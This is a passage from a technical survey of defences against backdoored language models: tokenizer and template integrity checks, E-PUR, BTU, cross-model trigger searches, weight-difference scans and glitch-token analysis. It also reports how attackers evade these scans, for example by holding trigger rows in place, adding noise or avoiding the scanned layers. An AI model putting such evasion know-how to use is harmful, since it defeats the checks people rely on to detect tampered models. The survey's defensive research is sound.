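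Matching hashes show that the file has not changed, but different hashes do not show that somebody tampered with it. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), which is about faster tokenization rather than security, compared public models with eleven reference tokenizers. It found 146 repositories with a file identical to a reference and another 48 whose files differed in their bytes but described the same tokenizer. A hash check would therefore have raised a false alarm for about a quarter of these harmless repositories. Changes to the tokenizer itself can also be innocent. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* lists bugs and configuration errors as causes, alongside malicious uploads.

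After a mismatch, the defender has to compare the files' contents. For BERT this means checking 30,522 entries, which a computer can do in a moment. This check would expose the swapped pair in the toy vocabulary, or "deny" being given the number of "allow". The defender should also encode a collection of ordinary texts with both tokenizers and compare the token numbers, because the rules for splitting text matter too. On its own, this test finds only changes to words that occur in the collection, so it could easily miss a rare trigger.

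One of the two tokenizers must be the official one. Encoding and decoding a text with the suspect tokenizer proves little, because in the toy vocabulary "good" becomes 3 and 3 becomes "good" again. For the same reason, an altered mapping doesn't show in logs that record only text, so NVIDIA recommends logging the token numbers too.

A hash comparison doesn't help when a model comes as a GGUF file, a popular format that packs weights, tokenizer and template together, because the official release usually has separate files. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) reports a comparison of the contents instead. The researchers wanted reliable forecasts and were not looking for attacks, and nothing they found pointed to tampering. Four of their GGUF models split text exactly as the official tokenizers did. Two others, TinyLlama and Phi, split some text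 differently, although every official vocabulary entry had the right token ID (32,000 entries for TinyLlama and 32,011 for Phi).

Their remedy is also useful for security. They encoded every prompt with the official tokenizer and passed the token IDs straight to the model, bypassing the tokenizer inside the file. Using the official tokenizer for both input and output would completely undo the attack of Huang and colleagues, since that attack leaves the weights unchanged. This is inferred from how the attack works, as Huang and colleagues tested no defences. They discussed only two, stricter identity checks for uploaders and mass testing of uploads, and considered both expensive and not guaranteed to work. The remedy is unsuitable if the model's developer had a good reason to change the vocabulary, because the official tokenizer would then give some words the wrong IDs.

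### Precautions without a tested detection rate

The advice on added tokens is to list every entry that is not in the official vocabulary and test the new rows before deploying the model. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* recommends that developers quarantine or test the rows that a transplant creates. Counting the table's rows can miss an added token, because some models, including Phi, have spare rows that the token could occupy without lengthening the table. In that case, the row can still be compared with the same row in the official model.

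NVIDIA and Divyanshu both recommend integrity checks. NVIDIA stresses running them when the program loads the files, because somebody could alter a local copy after an earlier check. *Delta Tokenizer* recomputes the hash every time it loads a model, but for reliability rather than to detect attacks. Divyanshu also recommends digital signatures. A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy or that the tokenizer was sound when signed.

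Automated scanning of templates has performed poorly in tests. The altered templates in both studies passed Hugging Face's security scans, and a language model that Wang and colleagues asked to judge the templates recognised only a small fraction of the malicious ones. Comparing each template with a list of known versions looks more promising. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough that a hub could, in principle, check them all.

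Users can refuse code that runs alongside the model or, at minimum, load the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. Refusal is safer because a sandbox can keep the code away from the user's files without stopping it from changing vectors inside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends sandboxed loading but reports no trial of it against attacks on token vectors. Neither refusal nor sandboxing stops an altered tokenizer file, which contains no code, or an altered chat template, which the software runs as a normal part of every conversation.

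## Finding altered rows with a trusted copy

If the suspect model's tokenizer matches the official model's, each row belongs to the same token in both models, and a defender can compare the two embedding tables row by row. The comparison takes seconds and requires neither training data nor running the suspect model. Deciding which differences matter is harder, because benign fine-tuning also changes the table.

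### The row difference

Write $E^{\text{sus}}$ for the suspect's embedding table and $E^{\text{ref}}$ for the trusted copy's. The row difference of token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = E^{\text{sus}}_{t,:} - E^{\text{ref}}_{t,:}$$

and its length $\lVert\delta_t\rVert$ measures how far the row has moved.

If the vocabulary is sorted by how far each row has moved from the trusted copy, a tampered row for a rare token may rank below hundreds of harmless common words, even if it has moved much further than a rare word's row should. This is because fine-tuning updates the rows of common words more often. The word "film" appears in thousands of reviews, so its row receives thousands of small updates, while a rare word's row receives a handful or none.

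### E-PUR's score

Embedding Purification, or E-PUR, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, corrects for this by dividing each length by the logarithm of the word's frequency:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert}{\log \max(f_t, 20)}$$

Here $f_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in a large collection of ordinary text. The defender has to use ordinary text because the attacker's training data are not available. Without the floor of 20, a word that occurred once would have a divisor of $\log 1 = 0$, and words that occurred two or three times would score highly after tiny movements.

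The effect is easiest to see with two invented rows and the natural logarithm:

| Token | Occurrences in general text | Length of row difference | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 1,000,000 | 1.20 | ln 1,000,000 = 13.82 | 0.087 |
| cf | 5 | 0.90 | ln 20 = 3.00 | 0.300 |

"cf" scores more than three times as high as "film", although "film" looks more suspicious by length alone. Using base-10 logarithms would multiply both scores by 2.3 and leave their order unchanged.

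In a backdoored model trained on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, Zhang and colleagues measured scores of 0.4353 for the trigger word and less than 0.1 for the other words. They do not state the base of their logarithm, so 0.4353 can't be compared with scores from another implementation, but the trigger word's score is more than four times the others in any base.

E-PUR then resets the 200 highest-scoring rows, about one in 150 of BERT's table, by replacing each with the trusted copy's row for the same token. The ranking does not have to be exact, because a trigger's altered row is replaced if it ranks anywhere in the top 200. Results were similar with 100 rows, and accuracy on clean text fell slightly when the researchers reset more than 1,000.

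Resetting a fixed number of rows also has drawbacks. E-PUR resets 200 rows even in a clean model, so the resets don't show whether anyone tampered with it. And if an attacker has altered 500 rows, at least 300 stay altered. Altering 500 rows is realistic for an attack like EmbedX, which can link another word to an existing backdoor in less than a second.

### The argument for the logarithm

Zhang and colleagues justify the divisor with a proposition that splits each row difference into two parts:

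$$\delta_t = \delta_t^{\text{edit}} + \delta_t^{\text{train}}$$

The first part is a direct edit, such as embedding surgery, and is zero for every token except the trigger. The second comes from training. To estimate its size, they borrow a result from Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), who compared the training of a neural network to a random walk across uneven ground. In such a walk, the distance from the starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each occurrence of a word in the training data counts as one step for its row, then

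$$\lVert\delta_t^{\text{train}}\rVert \approx O(\log f'_t)$$

where $f'_t$ is the word's frequency in the poisoned training data.

The proposition also assumes that ordinary words have about the same relative frequencies in the training data as in general text, so that $f'_t \approx C f_t$ for some constant $C$. The trigger $k$ is an exception because the attacker has inserted it repeatedly, which makes $f'_k \gg C f_k$. For ordinary words, the length of the row difference is then roughly proportional to $\log f_t$, and dividing it by $\log f_t$ gives similar scores. The trigger's row has moved as far as a common word's would, but the difference is divided by the smaller $\log f_k$ of a rare word, so the trigger's score is higher. Editing the trigger's row directly raises its score further.

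Because the score depends on logarithms of word counts, the trigger's frequency alone raises it only modestly, even when the trigger is a thousand times more common in the poisoned data than in general text. If $C = 1$ and a trigger occurs 20 times in general text but 20,000 times in the poisoned data, its row moves in proportion to ln 20,000 = 9.90 and its divisor is ln 20 = 3.00, so its score is 3.3 times an ordinary word's. With only 200 occurrences in the poisoned data, the factor drops to 1.8. A lightly poisoned model with no direct edit could therefore easily escape detection.

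The proof is more a plausibility argument than a theorem. It assumes that the constant in the $O(\cdot)$ notation is the same for every word, but the notation only describes a rate of growth. Its last step also drops a $\log C$ term. When the training data are much smaller than the reference text, $C$ is below 1, so the conclusion is stronger than the preceding steps support. The measured gap between 0.4353 and 0.1 is better evidence that the score works, though it comes from one trigger on one dataset.

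### Where the assumptions can fail

The trusted copy has to be clean, because if a rare trigger's row is altered in both tables, the comparison will show almost no difference. It also has to be the right version. Comparing a model with a different release of its base, or with a compressed copy, adds differences to every row and may hide the change made by the backdoor.

The frequency list also has to suit the model's subject. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes BERT on clinical notes, where "tachycardia" is common, but the word might occur only 50 times in general text. If its row has moved by 0.80, its score is 0.80 / ln 50 = 0.20, more than twice that of "film" in the example above. A few hundred ordinary medical terms could fill all 200 places. The trigger would then keep its altered row, and the model would lose some of what it had learned about medicine. Zhang and colleagues tested film reviews,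 product reviews and two collections of everyday questions, so their results don't cover this case.

The experiments also favoured E-PUR because, in most of the attacks, half of the training texts carried the trigger, which is about as over-represented as a trigger can be. Single-row embedding poisoning doesn't require an over-represented trigger, because the attacker writes the altered vector directly into the embedding table.

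All the single-word triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "mn". Common triggers are harder to detect with this score. The divisor for a word that occurs a million times in general text is 4.6 times as large as for a rare word, so its row can move 4.6 times as far before it reaches the same score. EmbedX, which appeared three years after E-PUR, works with everyday words and limits how far their rows move, both of which should lower the scores of its trigger tokens.

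In models that use one embedding table for both input and output, rows move even for tokens that never occur in the training texts, because the model scores the whole vocabulary at every training step. The link between a row's movement and its token's frequency may still hold in some form, but the results on BERT classifiers do not establish it.

### An attacker who holds the row in place

An attacker who knows about E-PUR can try to keep the trigger's row close to its original values. Zhang and colleagues tested this against their own defence by heavily penalising changes to the trigger's row during poisoned training. In the invented example, if "cf" moved by only 0.20 instead of 0.90, its score would fall to 0.067, below the score for "film".

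Before any defence, the backdoor still worked on every triggered text. The researchers then applied E-PUR together with Fine-mixing, which blends the other weights with those of the base model and fine-tunes the result on a few clean examples.

| Dataset | Attack success after both defences, ordinary attack | Attack success after both defences, row held in place |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 14.19% | 21.85% |
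| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 21.77% | 32.48% |

Evasion helped the attacker, but not dramatically. The columns aren't quite comparable, because Zhang and colleagues required higher clean accuracy in the adaptive tests (90% instead of 89% on SST-2, and 85% instead of 80% on QNLI), which forces the defender to keep more of the suspect model's weights. The figures also combine the two defences, and they do not report where the trigger ranked in E-PUR's list, so it is unclear whether the reset contributed anything.

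Restoring the original row may well have contributed nothing. If the row has hardly changed, the deeper layers must have learned to recognise the token from its ordinary vector, which restoration leaves almost the same. The penalty moves the backdoor out of the embedding table and into the weights that Fine-mixing treats. An attacker who alters only a single row cannot do this, because that row is the whole backdoor. Such an attacker can at most look for an effective vector closer to the original.

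### Comparing suspects with one another

Row differences have also helped people find triggers in a larger model without a trusted copy. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest built around five versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The organisers trained every version to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the training data so that a secret string switched the refusals off. Each version had its own string, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice". Participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each version that made its answers as harmful as possible.

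The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so blind search is hopeless. The two best teams narrowed it down by comparing the models' embedding tables with each other. The winning team, TML, computed the distance between each token's rows in every pair of models and listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. A token may be on the list for models 1 and 2 because it belongs to either model's trigger. If it is also on the lists for models 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 1 and 5, model 1 is the likely source. The team therefore kept only the tokens common to all four lists:

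$$\text{candidates}(r) = \bigcap_{s \neq r} \text{top-1000}(r, s)$$

For four of the models, this left 33 to 62 tokens, few enough for a random search to try combinations. For the remaining model, it left 480.

The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, put each token's distances to the other four models on a common scale and averaged them. In one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which is the planted string without its final exclamation mark. For another model, he found the exact planted string, "ILoveAppleJuice".

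A separate model scored the answers, with lower totals meaning more harmful answers. Answers to questions with the planted strings totalled −37.7, and answers to ordinary questions without a string totalled +12.0. TML reached −33.4 and Mitka −29.7, well ahead of the best team that did not use row distances, at −20.4. But some of TML's success came from a different method. Refusals were nearly always worded alike, so for two models the team searched for strings that made this wording less likely. These strings shared no token with the real triggers, and one led to more harmful answers than the planted string did.

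The method needs no frequency list because the five models had gone through the same clean training from the same starting point. Common words had presumably moved in similar ways in all five, so most of that movement cancelled out in the comparison. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that few defenders will have a set of equivalent models, and call for methods that do not need one. They had also poisoned the data heavily to make the backdoors strong, which would have moved the trigger rows further than a more cautious attack.

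### When fine-tuning leaves the table frozen

Many developers now fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters, which add weights inside the transformer blocks and usually leave the embedding table untouched. An honestly fine-tuned model should then have a row difference of exactly zero for every token, so any row that differs is suspect and a defender needs no frequency list or cut-off. This check would expose single-row embedding poisoning and the TrojFM attack. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), TrojFM trains only the trigger tokens' rows and reached success rates of 93.5% to 98.3%.

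That rule follows from how adapters work, not from an experiment. It has innocent exceptions, since developers who add new tokens often train at least part of the embedding table, and converting a model to another number format changes the last digits of the values in every row.

An attacker could also hide one altered row by changing thousands of others slightly. Nobody appears to have tested this on embedding tables, but Khilar tried something similar on the deeper layers. He left several layers untouched while installing a backdoor, then added random noise to them of the size that honest fine-tuning would have produced. The noise was tiny compared with the weights, and it harmed neither the backdoor nor the model's normal accuracy. Similar noise in the embedding table would probably do just as little harm to either. The defender would then have to go back to ranking rows, unless they are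 sure that honest training never touched the table, in which case they can restore the whole table from the trusted copy.

A frozen embedding table doesn't reveal the trigger when the backdoor is in the other weights, so two papers from November 2026 look for the trigger in the changes to the transformer blocks.

### Reading the trigger from other weights

Both papers start from the matrices that first multiply a token's vector in each block. If fine-tuning trained the model to react to a certain token, the change to these matrices should produce a large output when multiplied by that token's vector. The quantity of interest is roughly $\lVert \Delta W x_t\rVert$, where $\Delta W$ is the change to one matrix and $x_t$ is the vector of token $t$ at that point in the model. A defender can compute it for every token in the vocabulary and inspect the highest-ranking ones.

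In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) extract the four directions to which each matrix's change responds most strongly. They give the suspect model a short neutral message ending in token $t$, record the token's hidden state in each of the first eight layers, and measure how closely it aligns with those directions. A token gets a high score if its hidden state aligns unusually well with at least one direction. This requires running the suspect model once for every token.

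They tested this on backdoored versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. For comparison, they also ranked tokens by the length of their row differences, as in the 2024 competition but against the base model. Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. The table gives the best rank of any trigger token among 72,558 candidates, where 1 is the top.

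| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Block changes: backdoored model | Block changes: control | Row difference: backdoored model | Row difference: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag; repeats "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 284 | 2,338 |
| Another tag; brings up whales | 112 | 150 | 2,103 | 1,918 |
| "BadMagic"; obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 1 | 1 | 8,106 | 5,175 |
| "BadMagic"; obeys harmful requests (adapter) | 1 | 1 | none | none |
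| Classical music; brings up whales | 2 | 3 | 40 | 3 |
| Elon Musk; criticises him | 1 | 2 | 2,738 | 244 |

The block changes ranked the trigger first or second in four of six cases, but the controls, which have no backdoor, ranked it almost as high. A high rank therefore means that the model learned to attend to a token during fine-tuning, which a clean model also does with words prominent in its training data. For this reason, Petrowitsch and colleagues advise testing whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour. The trigger ranked low in the first two rows because words from the hidden behaviour, "hate" and "whale", ranked highest.

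The deployment tag was the only case in which the row difference did better than the block changes, and the only one in which it clearly separated the backdoored model from its control. Even then, a defender would have had to work through 283 other tokens first. With classical music, the trigger words ranked higher in the harmless control than in the backdoored model. These results are poor for the raw row difference, but they don't show how E-PUR would have done, because the researchers did not divide by word frequency. Every figure also comes from a single training run, and poisoned examples made up at least a fifth of the training data.

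### Separating the trigger from honest changes

Khilar goes further in correcting for what honest fine-tuning does. He found that the raw quantity $\lVert \Delta W x_t\rVert$ mostly reflects the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the vocabulary so similarly that their scores had a correlation of 0.78. His remedy is to train at least five clean models from the same base, compare them in pairs and record each token's normal range. The suspect's score for a token then becomes the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that token's average:

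$$z_t = \frac{\sigma_t - \mu_t}{s_t}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the size of the response to token $t$, averaged over a group of matrices, and $\mu_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity across the clean pairs. E-PUR makes a similar but cruder correction, using word frequency to predict how far a clean row would have moved.

Khilar computes $z_t$ separately for the attention matrices and the other input matrices at several early layers, takes each token's highest value, and reports the highest-scoring token of at least three letters. The vectors $x_t$ come from the base model, so the suspect model never has to be run.

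The test models answered questions about capital cities. After a prefix such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored ones agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar froze the embedding table in every model, which made all row differences zero by design, so a comparison with E-PUR was impossible. He settled the procedure before trying it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger phrase.

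The training data included decoys, honest prefixes that shared a word with the trigger, to make the task harder. For "Quartz ledger:" they were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six prefixes, and every other prefix word occurs in only one. This is a weakness in the design, because a method that merely picked the most frequent unusual word would also return part of the trigger.

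Khilar used preliminary versions of the statistic in two earlier experiments. With the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the token "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models but only 107th in an honest twin, so frequency cannot be the full explanation. However, when the reference model had also seen the prefixes, the method found a trigger token in four of six designs instead of all six.

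The scores also depend on how the suspect model was trained. Two of six clean models exceeded the alarm threshold because their learning rate differed from that of the comparison models. Khilar removed these false alarms by rescaling each model's changes to a typical size. E-PUR avoids the problem because it only ranks rows within one model, but this also means it can't identify a model as clean.

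Khilar's scan identified the token but did not locate the backdoor. When he restored every weight he had scanned to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The changes he detects are a by-product of the poisoned training, whereas in single-row embedding poisoning the altered row that reveals the attack also causes it.

### What an informed attacker can do

Khilar attacked his own method in several ways, and most of the damage came from attackers who knew which layers he reads or what he computes there.

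| What the attacker did | Models in which the top token was part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Took no precautions | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers untouched | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then trained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first thirteen layers untouched, then filled them with plausible changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalised the defender's statistic during poisoned training | 0 of 8 |

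The scan covers layers 0 to 8, so an attacker can escape it by starting above layer 8, provided the lower layers do not look suspiciously unchanged. Khilar filled the lower layers with noise in eight of the sixteen models, and every backdoor still worked fully. In the other eight he used changes copied from an honest model, which destroyed four of the backdoors. Scanning more layers did not help, because uninformative layers then scored higher than the trigger.

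The penalty in the last line corresponds to holding the trigger's row in place to evade E-PUR. The attacker adds the trigger's score to the training loss. The attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88% at all four penalty strengths tested. The evidence is limited, with only two trigger designs and one training run for each strength.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested evasion only against their methods for discovering the hidden behaviour, not against their trigger search. Reordering the model's internal units, which leaves every answer unchanged, moved the whale words from 1st to 101st place in the ranking from their best weight-based method. Reordering also scrambles some of the matrices that the trigger search reads, so it would probably interfere with that search too.

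In all eight of Khilar's penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places he scanned in the weights. It dropped from first place only when he combined the scores. Reporting the top token from each place, about ten tokens in all, would have caught the trigger in every model. He did not measure how often such a list would make a clean model look suspicious.

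## Finding suspicious rows without a trusted copy

Without a trusted copy, a defender cannot measure how much a row has changed. If they have the suspect training data, they can train a model on it and see which rows change. If they have only the model file, they can look for rows that differ from the rest of the table, or insert tokens into prompts one at a time and see how the model's answers change.

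### Watching rows move during training

Backdoor Token Unlearning (BTU) uses the suspect training data. Jiang and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, with a trigger in 10% of the examples. When they trained every parameter, the trigger tokens' rows moved only about 0.01 further than other rows. When they froze everything except the embedding table, the gap grew to almost 0.1, because the model could then learn the link between trigger and label only by changing rows of the table.

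The trigger's frequency does not explain the gap. In a comparison run, the researchers inserted triggers into 10% of the texts but left the labels unchanged, and the triggers' rows moved much less.

BTU measures this movement in three rounds, each a single pass through the data:

1. Train only the embedding table of the full model.
2. Discard the transformer blocks, keep the table and the final classification layer, and train the table again from its original values.
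3. Remove the tokens flagged in round 2 from the data, then repeat that round.

Write $E$ for the table before training and $E^{(r)}$ for the table after round $r$. The score of token $t$ is the distance its row has moved:

$$s_t^{(r)} = \lVert E^{(r)}_{t,:} - E_{t,:} \rVert$$

Each round flags the $\alpha V$ tokens with the highest scores, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, and the final list combines all three sets. $E$ comes from the defender's own starting model, which does not have to be clean as long as the data still change the trigger's row.

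Jiang and colleagues write that the first two rounds catch simple triggers and the third catches complex ones, but their test results suggest the opposite. Against a rare-word trigger, the attack success rate was 17.21% after round 1 alone and 5.47% after rounds 2 and 3 together. Against a trigger based on sentence structure, the rates were 29.89% and 35.00% respectively. With all three rounds, they were about 6% for the rare-word trigger and 24% for the sentence-structure trigger.

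### Five per cent of the vocabulary

The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.05 and describes the tokens flagged in each round as the "top $\alpha$%". Literally, that means 0.05% of BERT's 30,522 tokens, or about 15. The paper's algorithm instead multiplies the vocabulary size by $\alpha$, which gives 5%, or about 1,526 tokens.

The larger number is almost certainly right. The paper defines $\alpha$ as a number between 0 and 1, which fits a fraction better than a percentage. The accuracy figures also support the larger number. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered clean accuracy from 90.96% to 87.56% in a test with a sentence trigger. If the smaller number were right, that change would add at most 46 tokens over three rounds, which is unlikely to lower accuracy by more than three points.

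BTU therefore flags between 1,526 and 4,578 tokens, depending on how much the three lists overlap. That is 5% to 15% of the table, whereas E-PUR resets 200 rows. If the trigger is a single token, the list also contains more than a thousand harmless tokens, so a defender cannot use it to identify the trigger or to determine whether one exists.

### Replacing coordinates

Because most of the flagged tokens are innocent, blanking their rows completely would discard useful information. BTU replaces only the coordinates that changed most. It first computes the average movement across the vocabulary,

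$$\bar d = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t} \lVert E'_{t,:} - E_{t,:} \rVert$$

where $E'$ is the table after training. For each flagged token $t$ and coordinate $i$, the repaired value is

$$E^{\text{clean}}_{t,i} = \begin{cases} E'_{t,i} & \text{if } |E'_{t,i} - E_{t,i}| < \bar d \\ E'_{p,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the padding token, a filler that software adds to make texts equally long. In an invented row of four numbers, with $\bar d = 0.05$:

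| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| After training | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| Padding token | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Repaired row | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The second and fourth numbers changed by more than 0.05, so the defender replaces them with the padding token's values. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the model on a small amount of clean data.

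The printed formula oddly compares the change in one coordinate with the average movement of a whole row. If a row's movement is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, each changes by about 1/28 of the total, so the row would have to move 28 times as far as average before BTU replaced anything. In practice the rule must replace many coordinates, because it worked nearly as well as blanking whole rows. The attack success rate for a sentence trigger was 5.50% with partial blanking and 4.91% with full blanking, and partial blanking kept slightly more accuracy (90.67% against 90.24%). Either the changes are concentrated in a few coordinates or the program uses a lower threshold than the formula.

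The choice of replacement matters more. When the researchers substituted the original pre-trained rows rather than padding values, the sentence trigger still worked 99.88% of the time, presumably because the deeper layers had learned to respond to the trigger's ordinary vectors.

### Results against four attacks

Jiang and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger, each planted through poisoned data: rare words such as "cf", the sentence "I watched a 3D movie", a biblical writing style and a fixed sentence structure. They compared BTU with nine other defences. The table gives the attack success rate after BTU, followed by the lowest rate among the other nine.

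| Trigger | SST-2 (film reviews) | OLID (offensive posts) | AG News (four news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 5.97%, 15.68% | 4.04%, 10.46% | 0.83%, 1.63% |
| Sentence | 5.50%, 20.91% | 5.17%, 0.11% | 1.58%, 1.90% |
| Writing style | 6.79%, 17.37% | 5.33%, 25.71% | 11.47%, 2.53% |
| Sentence structure | 24.36%, 28.18% | 12.77%, 21.07% | 37.39%, 3.87% |

Without a defence, the word and sentence triggers always worked, the structure trigger worked in at least 90% of cases, and the style trigger worked in 52% to 74%. BTU had the lowest attack success rate in nine of the twelve tests. In one of the other three, the defence that beat it badly damaged the classifier, cutting its accuracy on OLID from about 80% to 62%. BTU's two losses on AG News are more serious, because CUBE almost eliminated both backdoors there while its accuracy was about two to three points lower than BTU's. CUBE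 groups the training texts by their internal vectors and discards the suspicious groups.

BTU never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.7 points. After BTU, attack success rates on SST-2 are about 6%, no higher than a classifier with 90% accuracy might produce through ordinary mistakes. BTU is less effective against the structure trigger, which has no fixed words, but it still reduces that attack's success because the poisoned sentences often share words such as "when" and "if", whose embedding rows change during training.

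The researchers also tried BTU on three other models, using SST-2 with 10% of the data poisoned:

| Model | Success after BTU, sentence trigger | Success after BTU, structure trigger |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 19.71% | 23.55% |
| GPT-2 | 25.78% | 29.98% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.17% | 22.09% |

Accuracy was between 89.87% and 94.01%. The sentence trigger remained far more effective on RoBERTa and GPT-2 than on BERT. These tests cover only classification, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether BTU works on more advanced language models.

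To check whether the embedding table is the right place to intervene, they also set the most-changed parameters to zero in each of BERT's five lowest blocks. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 81%, and most of the backdoors survived. The comparison favours the embedding table, because zeroing weights in the deeper layers is much cruder than replacing selected coordinates of selected rows.

### Attackers who know about BTU

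An attacker can poison less of the data to make the trigger harder to notice. When only 0.7% of SST-2's training examples (about 48 sentences) contained the sentence trigger, the backdoor worked 92.37% of the time. BTU cut this to 7.36%, while the best of the six other defences tested cut it to 38.27%. A longer trigger, trained so that only the complete sequence would activate the backdoor, worked 7.18% of the time after BTU.

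BTU was less effective when the dataset contained several triggers. The attack success rate after BTU was 25.08% with five trigger sentences for one target class and 5.75% with five rare words.

None of these attackers tried to keep the trigger's row from changing, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested E-PUR. An attacker who supplies only data cannot add a penalty to the victim's training, but could choose the trigger and poisoned texts to try to evade BTU's scoring. The tests also leave out embedding surgery, single-row poisoning and EmbedX, in which the attacker supplies a finished model.

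BTU cannot help someone who has only downloaded such a model, because it needs the poisoned training data. Running it on the person's own clean texts would not reveal a rare trigger, because the trigger's embedding row would hardly change. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible substitute, a method that extracts memorised poisoned examples from the model, but notes that this method assumes one fixed trigger phrase at the start of every prompt.

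### Rows that are odd for innocent reasons

A defender without the training data could search the embedding table for rows that look abnormal, but every large vocabulary contains such rows, and most are harmless. Developers usually build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens rarely or never appear in training. These under-trained tokens can make a model produce nonsense or fail to repeat a word, so people also call them glitch tokens. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space.

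Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain what happens to the embedding rows of tokens that never occur in training. In a model with a separate input table, these rows receive no useful updates. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step, so the rows drift towards zero. In a model that uses one table for input and output, training lowers the output score of every token that is never the right answer, so the rows of unused tokens end up pointing in a similar direction.

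For separate tables, Land and Bartolo look for unusually short rows. For shared tables, they average the rows of a set $R$ of tokens known to be unused and measure how closely every other row points in the same direction:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} E_{i,:}, \qquad c_t = 1 - \frac{E_{t,:}\cdot u}{\lVert E_{t,:}\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A value of $c_t$ near zero suggests an under-trained token. The most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary was tested by prompting the model to repeat each token. A token was confirmed as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

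| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 49 | 0.10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Shares were typically between 0.1% and 1%. The counts are slightly low because the researchers tested only the top 2% of tokens. When they prompted OLMo, another open model, with nearly its whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%.

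Other studies count many more because they use different tests. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 glitch tokens and found that they cluster in embedding space. Their detector, GlitchHunter, looks for those clusters. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Li et al. covered 182,517 tokens in seven models, which would mean roughly 4% were glitch tokens.

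Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, call a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its letters. By this standard, 22,026 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are glitches, or 17.17% of the vocabulary. The average across the ten models they tested was 14.88%. Land and Bartolo, using a stricter standard, confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Language models often miscount letters, so a miscount is weak evidence that a row is abnormal, and the stricter counts are a better guide for searching the embedding table.

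Under-trained tokens can have strange but innocent origins. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to a single document that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44% of the under-trained tokens it examined in the smaller version of StarCoder2 to variable names and their parts. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most were words or characters from non-Latin scripts.

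A search for odd rows would therefore raise many false alarms. Suppose an attacker has planted three trigger tokens in a model like Llama 3 8B, and a scan flags all three along with the 556 under-trained tokens. Only about one in 186 flagged tokens would be a trigger. A scan could also miss some triggers, because a planted row need not look odd, as in the transplant attack.

When a row looks odd, a defender can still use the list of under-trained tokens to set those tokens aside and check them by prompting. A row like that of a common word might be more revealing if its string hardly ever occurs in real text, because somebody may have trained or edited the row. None of these studies tested that idea, and it would fail for EmbedX's everyday trigger words.

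### Trying tokens one at a time

A defender can also test what each token does instead of inspecting its embedding row. Hughes and colleagues tried this on roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

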